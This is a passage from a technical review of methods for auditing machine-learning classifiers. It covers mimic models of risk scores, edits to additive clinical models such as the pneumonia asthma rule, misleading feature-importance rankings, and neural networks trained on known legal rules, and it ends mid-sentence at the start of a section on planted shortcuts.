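h_0 + Σ h_i(x_i) + Σ h_ij(x_i, x_j),

where h_i is a curve that shows how feature i changes the score, and h_ij does the same for a pair of features. To compare the two models, one subtracts one curve from the other. Tan and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals, so that they would not mistake noise for a difference. If a risk score did not rise evenly with the outcome rate, they rescaled it first.

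They checked the method on scores they knew something about. For a simple formula that predicts whether a person stopped by the police has a weapon, the mimic model recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other features a weight of zero. For a Chicago police score, the mimic model showed no effect for the eight features the police said they did not use.

The results for COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, were harder to interpret. The number of earlier offences had a similar effect in both models, but 18- and 19-year-olds had a low risk in the mimic model and one of the highest in the outcome model. If the difference is real, the score predicts "high risk" too rarely for this group. The evidence is weak, however, because people aged 18 to 20 made up only 3% of fewer than 7,000 records. The mimic model also rated women and African Americans as riskier than the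 recorded outcomes suggested, and those outcomes may reflect discrimination.

Such a comparison can fail if the secret score uses features that the auditor does not have. Tan and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the two models' errors were correlated. If a score uses employment, which also helps to predict reoffending, but the auditor's data lacks it, both models will make larger errors on the same people. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. COMPAS was also hard to imitate, with a typical error of about 2 points on a 10-point scale for every type of model they tried. Adding data on 3,000 more people hardly reduced the error, which also suggests that features were missing.

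To look for a missing class such as malaria, an auditor would train the mimic model on the classifier's score for that class rather than on its predicted labels. If none of the labels is malaria, the mimic model can't learn anything about malaria from them. The outcome model needs enough true malaria cases, so the method is weakest for rare classes. The auditor should also compare the two models' constants, h_0, because the curves, like attributions, leave out a penalty that applies to every input.

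### A surprising weight can be right

A mismatch can mean that the expectation is wrong and the model is right, though all these comparisons treat it as suspicious. In reviews of car products, the word "fit" predicts a negative review because people mostly mention fit when a part does not fit. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied how people react to such words.

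They trained a logistic regression for each of five product categories on 200,000 Amazon reviews and picked words with large weights that seemed to suggest the opposite sentiment from their weight, or no sentiment at all. They kept only words whose removal made the model significantly worse. Each of 300 participants judged four of these words. Participants said whether the word was a sign of a positive or a negative review, described situations in which people would use it that way, and said whether a model should treat it as strong evidence.

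Without help, participants chose the right direction half the time, no better than guessing. Only 25% of answers both gave the right direction and accepted the word as strong evidence. An audit that relied on their intuition would have raised many false alarms about a classifier that worked well.

Other groups saw a chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, examples of such reviews, or common phrases such as "without any problems". The chart improved participants' answers, but it did not help them explain the word or make the model seem easier to understand. Examples alone did not help them choose the right direction. The chart worked best when combined with examples or phrases, so a case review should show individual cases along with the counts.

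Every word in this part of the study was truly predictive, so accepting the word was always correct. The results therefore do not show that people can tell a surprising but valid feature from a fault in the model. Checking whether the feature improves predictions on held-out data cannot reliably separate the two either. In the intensive-care study, the disputed rules improved predictions for held-out patients from the same database and made them worse only on recoded or later records. Data from another source is a better test, and so is an explanation that someone can check, such as "people only mention fit when it is bad".

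A feature can also need a large weight even if it is unrelated to the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model has to use age to correct for this. A doctor who knows that the disease doesn't depend on age would expect age to have a weight of zero, even though the model needs it.

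*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the arithmetic for such features, which statisticians call suppressors. Let x_1 = s + d and x_2 = d, where s is the signal and d is a disturbance. Then x_1 − x_2 = s, so the correct weights are 1 and −1, even though x_2 contains no information about s. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (2025) warns that models built from one curve per feature, like those of Tan and colleagues, can have the same problem.

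*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses one remedy, which is to compare expectations with the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the example, the covariance of x_2 with the output is zero if the signal and the disturbance are unrelated. Covariance is closer than a weight to what doctors usually mean when they say that a symptom goes with a disease. But, as with some Shapley values, it can be large for a correlated feature that the model ignores. An auditor looking for a missing class therefore needs both the weights, which determine the prediction, and the covariances, which help to explain weights that look wrong.

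### Disagreement among experts and the use of language models

Averaging experts' answers can hide a split among them. If half the experts think a feature favours a class and half think it counts against it, the average is "no effect", which matches a model that ignores the feature. The auditor should keep each expert's answers and examine any split in case review.

Gennatas and colleagues used the spread of the ratings to decide how much to trust the clinicians. In one version of their method, the penalty on a rule is proportional to the gap between the two ranks divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The same gap counts three times as much when the standard deviation is 0.5 as when it is 1.5.

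Case reviewers can also favour a model because they know it is the improved one. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) guards against this by randomising which model's plot appears on the left and which on the right. Six clinicians compared two versions of a prostate cancer model, one of them constrained to fit clinical experience. Each clinician saw SHAP plots from both versions for 36 patients and chose between them. The researchers then analysed whether the choices depended on how different the plots were. An auditor could use the same design to compare a model before and after a repair.

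Experts' time is expensive, so some researchers ask language models instead. Qu and colleagues used BART, a language model from 2020, to estimate whether a word sounds positive or negative. Across 600 words, its estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the average judgement of five people. *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises* gives a language model the curves of a transparent model one at a time, so that it can point out those that conflict with its background knowledge of the subject. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* likewise proposes asking a language model whether the relationships that another model has learned are surprising.

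A language model could write expectations for thousands of diagnosis codes, which no group of doctors would have time to do. But the high correlation Qu and colleagues found was with people's first impressions, which were no better than guessing on words like "fit". The researchers chose these words because BART's estimates for them were also wrong or undecided. A language model used in place of doctors would repeat the same false alarms, and its agreement with a doctor would not be independent confirmation if both relied on the same common assumption.

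## Clinical models whose weights and missed patients were examined

Additive models are the easiest clinical models to compare with a doctor's expectations. They have a curve in place of each feature weight, and Tan and colleagues used this kind of model to audit risk scores. For a yes/no outcome with probability p, the model adds a constant and the values of the curves to get the log odds, or logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). A doctor can look at one curve at a time, and an engineer can change one curve without altering the others.

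*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) examines an additive model that estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Its data cover 46 features of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. Given one test patient who died and one who survived, the model assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 85% of the time (area under the curve, or AUC, 0.853). Age contributes about −0.4 to the log odds of death for patients in their twenties and 0.5 for those in their nineties. If the model's constant is −2.1, the log odds of an 11% risk, age alone moves the predicted risk from about 8% to 17%.

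### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In this model, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Doctors would expect the opposite, because asthma is also a lung disease. As Weld recounts in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), the researchers who first noticed this checked the data and concluded that treatment probably explained it. Asthma patients typically received prompt and aggressive care for lung problems, so fewer of them died. The data had no feature for that care, so its effect showed up in the asthma term.

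An example with invented numbers shows why the rule is dangerous. Suppose 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die under ordinary care, but the hospital gives them intensive care and 10% die. Among other pneumonia patients, 12% die. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a 10% risk of death for asthma patients. If the hospital then reserves intensive care for patients with a predicted risk above 11%, the asthma patients lose that care and 20% of them die.

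A test set from the same hospital cannot reveal this fault, because its asthma patients also received intensive care, so a predicted risk of 10% matches what happened to them. The model starts missing patients only when its predictions change who gets treated. A reader who knows that asthma should not protect anyone can spot the problem in advance from the asthma term. Weld points out that a missing feature can produce such a rule in any kind of model, but an additive model makes it easy to see.

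An expert can set the asthma term to zero, as Wang and colleagues did with a physician. The edited model gives asthma patients an average risk, other things being equal, which may still be too low. Weld also suggests adding a feature for whether the patient has recently seen a lung specialist and retraining the model. Asthma by itself would then probably raise the predicted risk.

### Editing the curves

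The age curve had two odd jumps. Between 86 and 87, the predicted probability of death rose by 4.89%. Past 100, it fell to about that of patients 30 years younger. Weld speculates that doctors treated patients less aggressively in their late eighties and more aggressively once they reached 100. For the drop past 100, Wang and colleagues also consider good genes, or outliers among the few patients of that age. They note that finding the cause would take further experiments.

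The physicians were mainly worried about predicted risks that were too low, because those patients might not get the care they needed. The team used an editing tool called GAM Changer to make risk change linearly between ages 81 and 87 and to give everyone over 100 the same risk as slightly younger patients.

Changing the curve for the oldest patients affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample used for checking. The model wrongly predicted death for two more of them, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. Such a small change is little evidence of whether the edit was right. Both patients survived, but the records cannot show whether they would have survived with less care.

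Wang and colleagues also edited a model that predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had data on 26,564 children. The predicted risk dipped slightly at temperatures of 103–104°F. Doctors may have waited to see whether fever medicine worked, and so started sepsis treatment too late for the data to include it. The team flattened the dip so that these children would not appear healthier than they were.

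The predicted risk also fell when blood pressure was more than 15 points below normal for the child's age. Very low readings are often measurement errors, but they can also signal sepsis, so the team raised the predicted risk for all these readings. The physician accepted more false alarms to miss fewer children. Wang and colleagues might instead lower predicted risks for prostate cancer screening, because they consider false alarms more harmful there.

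Experts do not always agree on whether to edit a model. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a loan model that gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score than those with a little. Five found this reasonable because people without debt have little experience of repaying loans. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one because they thought applicants should not get a lower score for having no debt.

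### A fault that editing cannot repair

Gennatas and colleagues found, through their clinicians' ratings, that many oxygen ratios in the MIMIC-II intensive-care data were averages filled in for missing values. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) shows that these averages produce a sharp drop in an additive model's predicted risk of death at a ratio of 332. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) puts the drop at about 323 and reports that 60% of patients had the filled-in value. Doctors often skip this measurement when a patient seems to have enough oxygen, so many low-risk patients were given the same ratio.

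A patient whose measured ratio is close to that value has impaired lungs, but the model assigns this patient the low risk of the healthier group. Raising the curve at that point would overstate the healthier group's risk. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend giving missing values a separate code, such as −1, which requires retraining the model. Overall accuracy barely reflects the fault because the predictions are right for most patients at that point.

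More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values can make the error affect more patients. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that estimate each missing ratio from the patient's other measurements. The true ratios were probably near 1,000, but both methods filled in lower values, which reduced the predicted risk for patients with real ratios anywhere from 0 to 800.

### Different curves from the same data

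How developers fit the model also affects whether a doctor sees a suspicious dip. Chang and colleagues compared several types of additive model on ten datasets. The four best had average AUCs between 86.4% and 86.6%, but their curves differed. On the intensive-care data, a model built from small decision trees showed the drop at 332. A model built from splines, which are smooth curves, could not show such a sharp drop. Its curve was distorted between 300 and 600, and it underestimated the risk of patients in that range. A doctor would have found less to object to in the smooth curve, although its error affected a wider range of patients.

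Tree-based curves can also show jumps that are not real. The blood pressure curve had dips near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to treatment thresholds. Patients just above a threshold receive more aggressive care, so fewer die. But when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. Jumps at these values are therefore weak evidence of a treatment effect.

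Models that rely on as few features as possible can hide an effect altogether. On census data about incomes, such a model's prediction error was 5% higher than the ordinary tree-based model's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race the census listed as "Other". Chang and colleagues warn that a model could leave out a feature that matters only for a rare disease and still be accurate. An auditor can fit several types of additive model to see which patterns persist across them.

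### Opioid misuse: a plausible ranking and many missed people

Many clinical studies publish a ranking of feature importance instead of curves. Importance is often a single positive number per feature, which does not show whether the feature counts for or against a diagnosis.

Washton and Toma trained three models to detect people who had ever misused prescription painkillers (*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, 2026). Their data came from a US national survey, so the labels are self-reported. Of the 1,937 people in the test set, 226 reported misuse. The table also includes a hypothetical model that flags nobody.

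| Model | Missed (of 226) | Recall | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, threshold 0.5 | 139 | 38.5% | 119 | 86.7% |
| Decision trees, threshold 0.33 | 110 | 51.3% | 207 | 83.6% |
| RUSBoost | 118 | 47.8% | 170 | 85.1% |
| Flags nobody | 226 | 0% | 0 | 88.3% |

RUSBoost trains each tree on a sample with equal numbers of both classes. The model that flags nobody is the most accurate of the four. The most accurate of the other three missed 61.5% of the people who had reported misuse, even though its training weighted a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm.

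Lowering the threshold to 0.33 found 29 more people and caused 88 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if missing a person is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

Counting predictions would not have exposed the problem, because false alarms offset most of the missed cases. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flagged 206 people, 0.91 times the true number.

Washton and Toma report that alcohol use was the most important feature in the model with the lower threshold, followed by heroin use, age and marital status. They consider this ranking clinically plausible, but the model missed 49% of the cases.

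The ranking measures how much each feature improves the splits in the decision trees. The threshold is applied after the trees are built, so changing it alters the number of missed people but not the ranking. Washton and Toma argue that a ranking from the model with the higher threshold would have been misleading, but they describe the two models as differing only in the threshold. They also report AUCs of 0.724 and 0.741, which a change of threshold cannot explain, so they may have trained the trees twice. A reader needs the confusion matrix, which gives the number of correct and incorrect predictions for each class, to see the difference between 139 and 110 missed people.

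### Student depression: the implausible model missed fewer

Washton, Owens and colleagues (2026) used feature importance to check whether a model was plausible in *Identifying predictors of student depression through validated machine learning pipelines*. They trained RUSBoost on 27,901 student records, once with fixed settings and once with tuned settings. The table gives importance relative to the top feature, a history of suicidal thoughts.

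| | Fixed settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of academic pressure | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Importance of study satisfaction | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Importance of sleep duration | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| Importance of family history | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| Depressed students missed (of 2,450) | 309 | 358 |
| Recall | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| False alarms (of 1,735) | 384 | 313 |
| Accuracy | 83.4% | 84.0% |

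The researchers considered the version with fixed settings implausible because it gave almost no importance to several known risk factors, such as poor sleep and a family history of mental illness. But it missed 49 fewer depressed students, though it also raised 71 more false alarms. Someone who wanted to miss as few depressed students as possible would have chosen the wrong version if they had relied on the plausibility check.

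Clinical knowledge is also a doubtful standard here because the dataset is synthetic. A program generated the depression labels from weighted combinations of the features, so a good model should reproduce that program's weights, even if they conflict with what doctors know about sleep. Logistic regression, which also uses a weighted sum, was the most accurate model at 85.0%. Washton and colleagues rejected it because its accuracy did not improve with more training data. But a model with so few weights may have learned all it could from the smallest training sample, which had nearly 2,000 records.

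Another of their models, naive Bayes, much more clearly missed cases of depression. Its precision was 98% but its recall was only 34%, so it predicted depression about a third as often as it occurred.

### Dialysis: the same top features for found and missed patients

*Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival* (Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares the explanations for a model's correct and incorrect predictions. The model predicts which severely ill patients will benefit from continuous dialysis, which is gentler than standard dialysis and runs over a longer period. The data came from 8,986 patients in two hospital systems, including 1,562 who never received continuous dialysis.

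The AUC was 0.848 for all test patients, but 0.770 and 0.796 for the dialysis patients of the two hospital systems. The patients who never received dialysis probably made the task easier. In a separate test, a model trained at one hospital system had an AUC of 0.835 there but 0.633 at the other.

The researchers computed SHAP values for 3,282 patients and grouped the patients by whether the model had predicted a benefit and whether it was right. The ten most important features were largely the same in all four groups, so a list of top features could not have distinguished the missed patients from those the model found.

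Statistical tests did find that the values of ten features differed between missed and correctly identified patients, and that the values of 36 differed between false alarms and patients who the model correctly predicted would not benefit. Some differences are unsurprising, because the model uses these features to select patients. The differences can help an auditor describe the patients a model misses, but only after the outcomes show who those patients are.

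None of the importance rankings in these three studies would have revealed the missed patients without the confusion matrix. The asthma term was more useful because it showed the direction of an effect, and doctors knew which direction to expect.

### Omissions that a model learns from its labels

All of these models predict a single yes/no outcome. Weld noted in 2018 that the additive models he described were limited to two classes, and that nobody knew whether people could still understand and edit them with more classes. A medical coding model may have thousands of codes, too many for a doctor to read a curve for every feature of each one.

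Test sets contain few cases of rare codes, and labels may be incomplete even for common codes. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding Dataset* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) estimates that the records omit up to 35% of some frequent codes. A model can learn these omissions and also miss the code combinations that a narrow output layer rules out.

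Suppose hospital staff leave out a code at random in 35% of the cases where it applies. If a patient has the diagnosis with probability p, the record contains the code with probability 0.65p, and a model trained on the records learns to estimate this lower probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the model assigns the code only if p is above 0.5/0.65, or about 77%, so patients with a probability between 50% and 77% no longer get the code. If staff left out the code in half of the cases where it applies, the model's estimate would be only 50% even for a patient who definitely had the diagnosis, and it would never assign the code.

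The feature weights might look sensible, because multiplying a small probability by 0.65 lowers its logit by about 0.43 whatever the symptoms, which has the same effect as lowering the bias term. The weights are more informative if the omissions follow a pattern. For example, if surgical wards often leave out the code for high blood pressure, the model may learn a negative weight for surgery when predicting high blood pressure, and a doctor could object to that weight.

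Test scores can also be misleading, because the test labels have the same gaps. A model that assigned the code to exactly the right patients would have a measured precision of 65%, because 35% of its correct assignments would count as false alarms. Experts have to recode a sample of the patients' notes to estimate the true recall.

Labels can also be incomplete in yes/no models. The sepsis model learned which children received treatment for sepsis, so a child with untreated sepsis counts as a negative case. In the opioid survey, anyone who concealed their misuse also counts as a negative case.

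### Faults that readers overlooked

Published cases describe the faults that researchers found, so they cannot show how many they overlooked. The pneumonia data, already known for the asthma rule, contained another fault that Chen and colleagues say previous users had not noticed. The data contained no heart rates between 38 and 125, a range that includes normal values. For 91% of patients, the heart rate was missing and stored as 0, apparently because hospital staff tended not to record normal values.

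The model's heart-rate curve added −0.04 to the log odds of death for these patients, but it would add 0.22 for a patient with a recorded heart rate in the normal range, because the model had only abnormal heart rates on either side of that range to learn from. A hospital that did record normal heart rates would therefore get risk estimates that were too high. Editing the curve works in this case, and Chen and colleagues lowered it between 38 and 125 to match its value at 0.

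Chen and colleagues wrote a program that searches for sharp spikes at a feature's average, where filled-in values often lie. It flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features in the intensive-care data. One was heart rate, whose curve had a spike that the researchers had missed when they looked for faults by eye. The program detects only such spikes, so it would not have found the asthma rule.

Two people who read the same model independently can roughly estimate how many faults they both missed. Suppose one finds 10 faults, the other finds 8, and 4 faults are on both lists. The second reader found 40% of the first reader's faults. If that reader also found 40% of all faults, there are about 20 in total, and 6 of them are still unfound. The true number is probably higher, because both readers are likely to notice the same obvious faults and overlook the same subtle ones.

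## Networks trained on cases whose rules are known

Some researchers in law first write the rule for a decision, generate cases from it, and train a network on those cases. They then check whether the network learned each part of the rule. Because they know the rule, they do not have to estimate how many faults they overlooked.

### A benefit with six conditions

In *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993), Bench-Capon invented a welfare benefit that pays pensioners to visit a spouse in hospital. Applicants must meet all six conditions in the table. The last column shows the share of people who would fail each condition if their details were random. These shares follow from the value ranges that Steging, Renooij and Verheij used when they repeated the experiment in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021).

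| Condition | Random people who fail it |
|---|---|
| Age of at least 60 (women) or 65 (men) | 62% |
| Contributions paid in at least four of the last five years | 81% |
| Married to the patient | 50% |
| Not absent from the UK | 50% |
| Capital below £3,000 | 70% |
| Home within 50 miles of the hospital for an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away for an out-patient | 50% |

The conditions involve 12 features, because each contribution year is a separate feature. Bench-Capon added 52 features that had no effect on the outcome. Half of his 2,400 training cases met every condition. The others formed six groups of 200, one for each condition. Each case in a group failed that group's condition, and the case's remaining features were random.

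He trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between input and output). On 2,000 new cases generated in the same way, they were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time, respectively.

Bench-Capon then made up people who met the other five conditions and varied only their age and sex. The networks with one and two hidden layers classified these people as entitled even at very low ages. The third network, the least accurate of the three, responded to age, but it classified people who were far too young as entitled and put the age limits for men and women 15 years apart instead of 5. When he varied distance and patient type instead, all three networks classified everyone as entitled.

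### Why four conditions were enough

A case that fails one condition usually fails others too. If a network has learned four conditions and treats everyone as meeting the other two, it correctly labels the 1,200 entitled cases and the 800 cases built to fail one of the four. The remaining 400 cases were built to fail one of the two conditions it hasn't learned. Bench-Capon assumed that each of the four learned conditions would rule out half of the cases still left, so the network correctly rejects another 200, 100, 50 and 25. It mislabels only 25 of the 2,400 cases, an accuracy he gives as 98.95%.

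The real figure can be higher, because random people fail some conditions more than half the time. Steging and colleagues report that ineligible cases fail 4.1 conditions on average. With the shares in the table, a case built to fail on age or distance has a 1.4% chance of meeting the conditions on contributions, marriage, absence and capital. A network that ignores both age and distance would then mislabel about 6 of 2,400 cases, for an accuracy of 99.8%.

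By the same arithmetic, only about one of the 2,400 training cases would fail on distance alone, so the networks had little to learn from.

Bench-Capon also tested the networks on cases in which every ineligible person failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. A network that had missed two conditions but learned the other four perfectly would have scored 83%, so his networks must also have applied at least one of the other four too loosely.

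The networks did not label people "not entitled" when the only condition they failed was one the network had not learned, such as a 40-year-old who failed the age condition but met the other five. Overall, the networks gave this label to roughly the right number of people, and its recall on the ordinary test cases was at least 97%, so neither figure would have made an auditor suspicious.

### The replication

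Steging and colleagues trained networks of the same shapes with modern software and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their type A training sets followed Bench-Capon's original design. In their type B sets, each ineligible case failed exactly one condition. They generated each type in two sizes, 2,400 and 50,000 cases.

They also built two test sets that a network can answer correctly only if it has learned one particular condition. In one, everyone met the other five conditions, so eligibility depended only on age and sex. In the other, eligibility depended only on distance and patient type. The table gives the accuracy of the network with one hidden layer.

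| Training set | Type A test | Type B test | Age and sex | Distance and patient type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, 2,400 cases | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| Type B, 2,400 cases | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.4% | 85.77% |
| Type A, 50,000 cases | 99.8% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| Type B, 50,000 cases | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

A network that accepted everyone would score 42.5% on the age test and 50% on the distance test. The network trained on 2,400 type A cases therefore learned nothing useful about distance. It made few mistakes on eligible people, so its 52% on the age test means it accepted more than 80% of the people who were too young.

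With 50,000 type A cases, the network still accepted about 70% of the people who failed only on age or only on distance. It scored 99.8% on the ordinary test, which a network could do without using either condition. The larger training set contained more cases that failed on one of these conditions alone, but they still made up only about one in a thousand.

To test whether such networks could learn these two conditions at all, Steging and colleagues created a simplified benefit with no other conditions and only four features. Accuracy was about 98% or higher on every test, even after training on type A cases. A network that ignored distance would mislabel nearly 10% of the type A cases in this version, so ignoring it lowered accuracy much more than it did with the original benefit. But the simplified benefit also had no noise features, so the comparison does not show how much each change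 helped.

### People who are not to blame under Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real rule. Two articles of the Dutch civil code determine when people must repair damage they have caused. The researchers expressed these articles as five conditions on ten yes/no features. The features allow 1,024 possible cases, and 112 of them carry a duty to repair.

One condition is imputability. According to the text of the law, which Steging, Renooij and colleagues reprint in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, an act is imputable to people if it was their fault, or if the law or common opinion makes them answerable for its cause. (The published formulas appear to swap the names of imputability and unlawfulness, but the sizes of the test sets match the legal text.)

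Networks trained on all possible cases were almost perfect, though the researchers point out that a lookup table would then be enough. They also trained networks on 500 cases, half of them with a duty to repair. The network with three hidden layers scored 98% on similar cases and 97% on the full set of 1,024. On 128 cases where only imputability was in question, it scored 91.45%. But 112 of these cases involve a duty to repair, so a network that always predicted a duty to repair would score 87.5%.

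The missing label here is "no duty to repair" for people who unlawfully caused damage but are not answerable for it. The network missed most of the 16 such cases in the targeted test set, though the reported figures disagree on how many. Steging and colleagues report an average output of 0.875 on these cases, where 0 would be correct, and conclude that the network got 87.5% of them wrong. That would mean 14 mistakes and an accuracy of 89%, but the accuracy they report implies about 11 mistakes, or two thirds of the 16.

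The small training set probably contained too few of these 16 cases. Steging and colleagues say that it covered 35.35% of the possible cases, which matches all 112 cases with a duty to repair and 250 of the other 912. On average, such a set would include four or five of the 16. The network labelled about five of the 16 correctly, so it may mostly have memorised the ones it had seen.

### Repairing the networks with different training cases

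For the invented benefit, changing the training cases corrected most of the problem. The network trained on 50,000 type B cases scored 98.51% and 97.17% on the targeted tests, and its accuracy on type A cases fell by only 0.16 percentage points. Averaged over the runs, the output of the networks with three hidden layers switched at the correct ages of 60 and 65. With 2,400 cases, the improvement was smaller, and accuracy on the type A test fell by almost 3 points.

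Bench-Capon had tried the same repair in 1993. His network with three hidden layers never got much above 80%. His other two networks reached about 98% on the single-failure test, but the age limits in his plot were 45 for women and 50 for men, both 15 years too low. If ages are spread evenly, such an error lowers the score on that test by only about two percentage points. A network can therefore score well even on a test made of harder cases and still have a wrong age limit, which shows up when its output is plotted against age.

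Real applicants may resemble type B more than type A. Bench-Capon suggested that people with no chance of getting a benefit rarely apply, so real refusals would tend to involve one or two failed conditions and near misses. He did not consider this argument conclusive, because it assumes that applicants understand the conditions. An auditor with records of past refusals can count how many conditions each applicant failed, at least for the conditions that are written down.

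Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), applied the repair to a more complicated rule. Legal experts had broken down Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial, into 32 yes/no factors grouped under five issues. A case counts as a violation only if all five issues are true. The researchers generated 5,000 training cases and measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

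The network scored 99.49 on ordinary cases, but 93.09 and 94.94 on targeted tests of the two most complex issues. After training on cases in which every non-violation failed a single issue, it scored 98.34 and 99.08 on those tests, and 99.90 on ordinary cases. The benefit was largest for small training sets. When the researchers flipped some of the factors to introduce errors, the new training cases still tended to give better results on the targeted tests until about 40% of the factors were wrong.

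### Using the rule to judge weights and attributions

The same experiments test an audit that compares weights or attributions with expert expectations, in a case where the expectations are known to be correct. Raw weights did poorly. Bench-Capon reports that in the retrained networks the weights did not show that sex mattered more than some of the noise features, even though the networks' outputs showed the correct five-year difference between men and women. An expert who relied on the weights would have wrongly flagged the networks as missing this difference.

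Bench-Capon also trained a network in reverse, to predict the features from the outcome. For an entitled person, the nine features furthest from the neutral value of 0.5 all belonged to the rule. Two noise features came next, followed by sex. Distance and patient type stayed near 0.5, because an entitled person can have any value of either, as long as the combination satisfies the rule. The reversed network learned directly from the cases, so its outputs describe the cases and do not show what the original networks had learned.

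Modern attribution methods did better but also failed in one important case. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, computed SHAP values for the benefit networks on 500 type A test cases and listed the 20 features with the largest average effect. For the network trained on 2,400 type A cases, sex and patient type were not on the list and distance ranked among the noise features, so an expert would have noticed that something was wrong.

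For the network trained on 50,000 type A cases, patient type and distance both had large effects. Only sex had a small effect, which is reasonable because sex matters only between the ages of 60 and 64. An expert would probably have approved this network, although it scored only 64% on the distance test. The researchers also examined 120 LIME explanations, and none contradicted the SHAP results.

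This comparison used the size of the effects. Comparing their signs would be stricter, since distance should count against the relatives of in-patients and in favour of the relatives of out-patients. But the network did better than chance on the distance test, so the signs may have been right and the effects too weak. An effect is strong enough only if failing one condition outweighs meeting the other five. In type A training, most ineligible people failed several conditions, so a network could learn to add up several small penalties without making any one of them large enough to decide the case.

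Average attributions over ordinary cases are a poor way to detect whether the network gives distance too little weight, because few people fail on distance alone. It would be better to compute the attributions for those people and check whether the penalty for distance is large enough to change the answer. But this requires building targeted test cases, and once the auditor has those, running the network on them is enough.

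### Using the rule to write test cases

Test cases are a better use of the same expert knowledge here. They exposed the fault in both type A networks, they show how many people each network misclassifies, and they require no access to the weights. But they test only the conditions that someone thought to include. Steging and colleagues chose two of the benefit's six conditions because Bench-Capon had already found problems with them, and the results on type B cases suggest that the smaller type A network also had other faults.

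Which condition a program misses also depends on how it learns. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law* describes several earlier studies that used the benefit data. A program called HeRo, which learns explicit rules, was highly accurate but left out the condition on contributions. An expert could see this gap by reading the rules. In another study, an expert explained six misclassified cases to a rule-learning program. The program then found rules that were correct except for a slightly wrong distance limit.

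Attributions can help decide where to test. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, studied classifiers of film reviews, news articles and software issue reports. They used attributions to find the words that most influenced a prediction, then had a language model rewrite the text around those words without changing its meaning. This produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler ways of altering the text. Their test cases are meant to keep the correct label, whereas a targeted case for a missing label has to change it. Some of the rewrites are also debatable, such as one that changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which many readers would no longer consider equally positive.

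A brief literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that applied attributions to the benefit or tort datasets, although the data are public. The closest recent work uses real judgments, for which no complete rule exists. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) computes SHAP, LIME and other explanations for a language model that predicts court decisions, using cases in which law students marked the passages they considered responsible for the outcome. Attributions can be compared with these markings, but the markings do not show how the decision would change if a passage were different, so they cannot directly supply test cases.

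### When nobody has the complete rule

Most fields have no complete written rule. Experts have written one for Article 6, but they would have to read each real judgment and record the 32 factors by hand, so Steging and colleagues generated artificial cases instead. Their tests show whether a network learned the experts' rule, but not whether judges follow it.

Designing a targeted test set normally requires the complete rule, because each case must meet every condition except the one being tested. An auditor who knows only one condition could instead start from a real case with a confirmed label. A person who rightly received the benefit meets all its conditions, including any that nobody has written down. If the auditor changes only this person's age, to 40, the correct answer becomes "not entitled".

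This works only if the expert is certain that the change reverses the answer. In medicine, few single findings rule a diagnosis in or out, and changing one finding can produce a combination that no real patient could have.

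## Planted faults and whether people find them

Even without a complete rule for a task, researchers can put a known defect into a model and see whether an audit finds it. They also need to test the audit on models without the defect, because an audit that flags every model will catch every fault. Suppose a classifier is missing predictions for 20 of its 1,000 classes. If an audit flags 16 of those 20 but also a tenth of the other 980, only 16 of its 114 warnings are correct.

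The main experiments of this kind planted shortcuts, which researchers can do by editing the training images. The resulting model may miss a large part of a class.

### How a shortcut hides part of a class

Suppose a network estimates a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. In its training data, every pre-puberty image has a hospital tag in the corner, and no other image has one. Let the margin of "pre-puberty" over a later stage be

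6·tag + bones − 3,

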